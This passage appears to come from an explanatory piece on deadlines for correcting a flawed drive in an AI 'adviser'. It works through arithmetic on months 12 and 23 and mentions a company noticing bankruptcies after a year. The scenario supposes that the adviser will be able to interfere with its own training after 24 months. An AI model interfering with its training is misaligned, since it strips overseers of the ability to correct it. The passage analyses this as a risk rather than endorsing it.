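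The results would help designers work out how late they can start correcting a drive and still finish before the handoff. Suppose the adviser will be able to interfere with its training after 24 months. If a mistake takes as long to undo as it lasted, the designers must start correcting it by month 12. If any mistake takes a month to undo, they can wait until month 23. The company noticed the bankruptcies after a year, so in the first case it would have to rewrite the drive that week, with no time for a second attempt.
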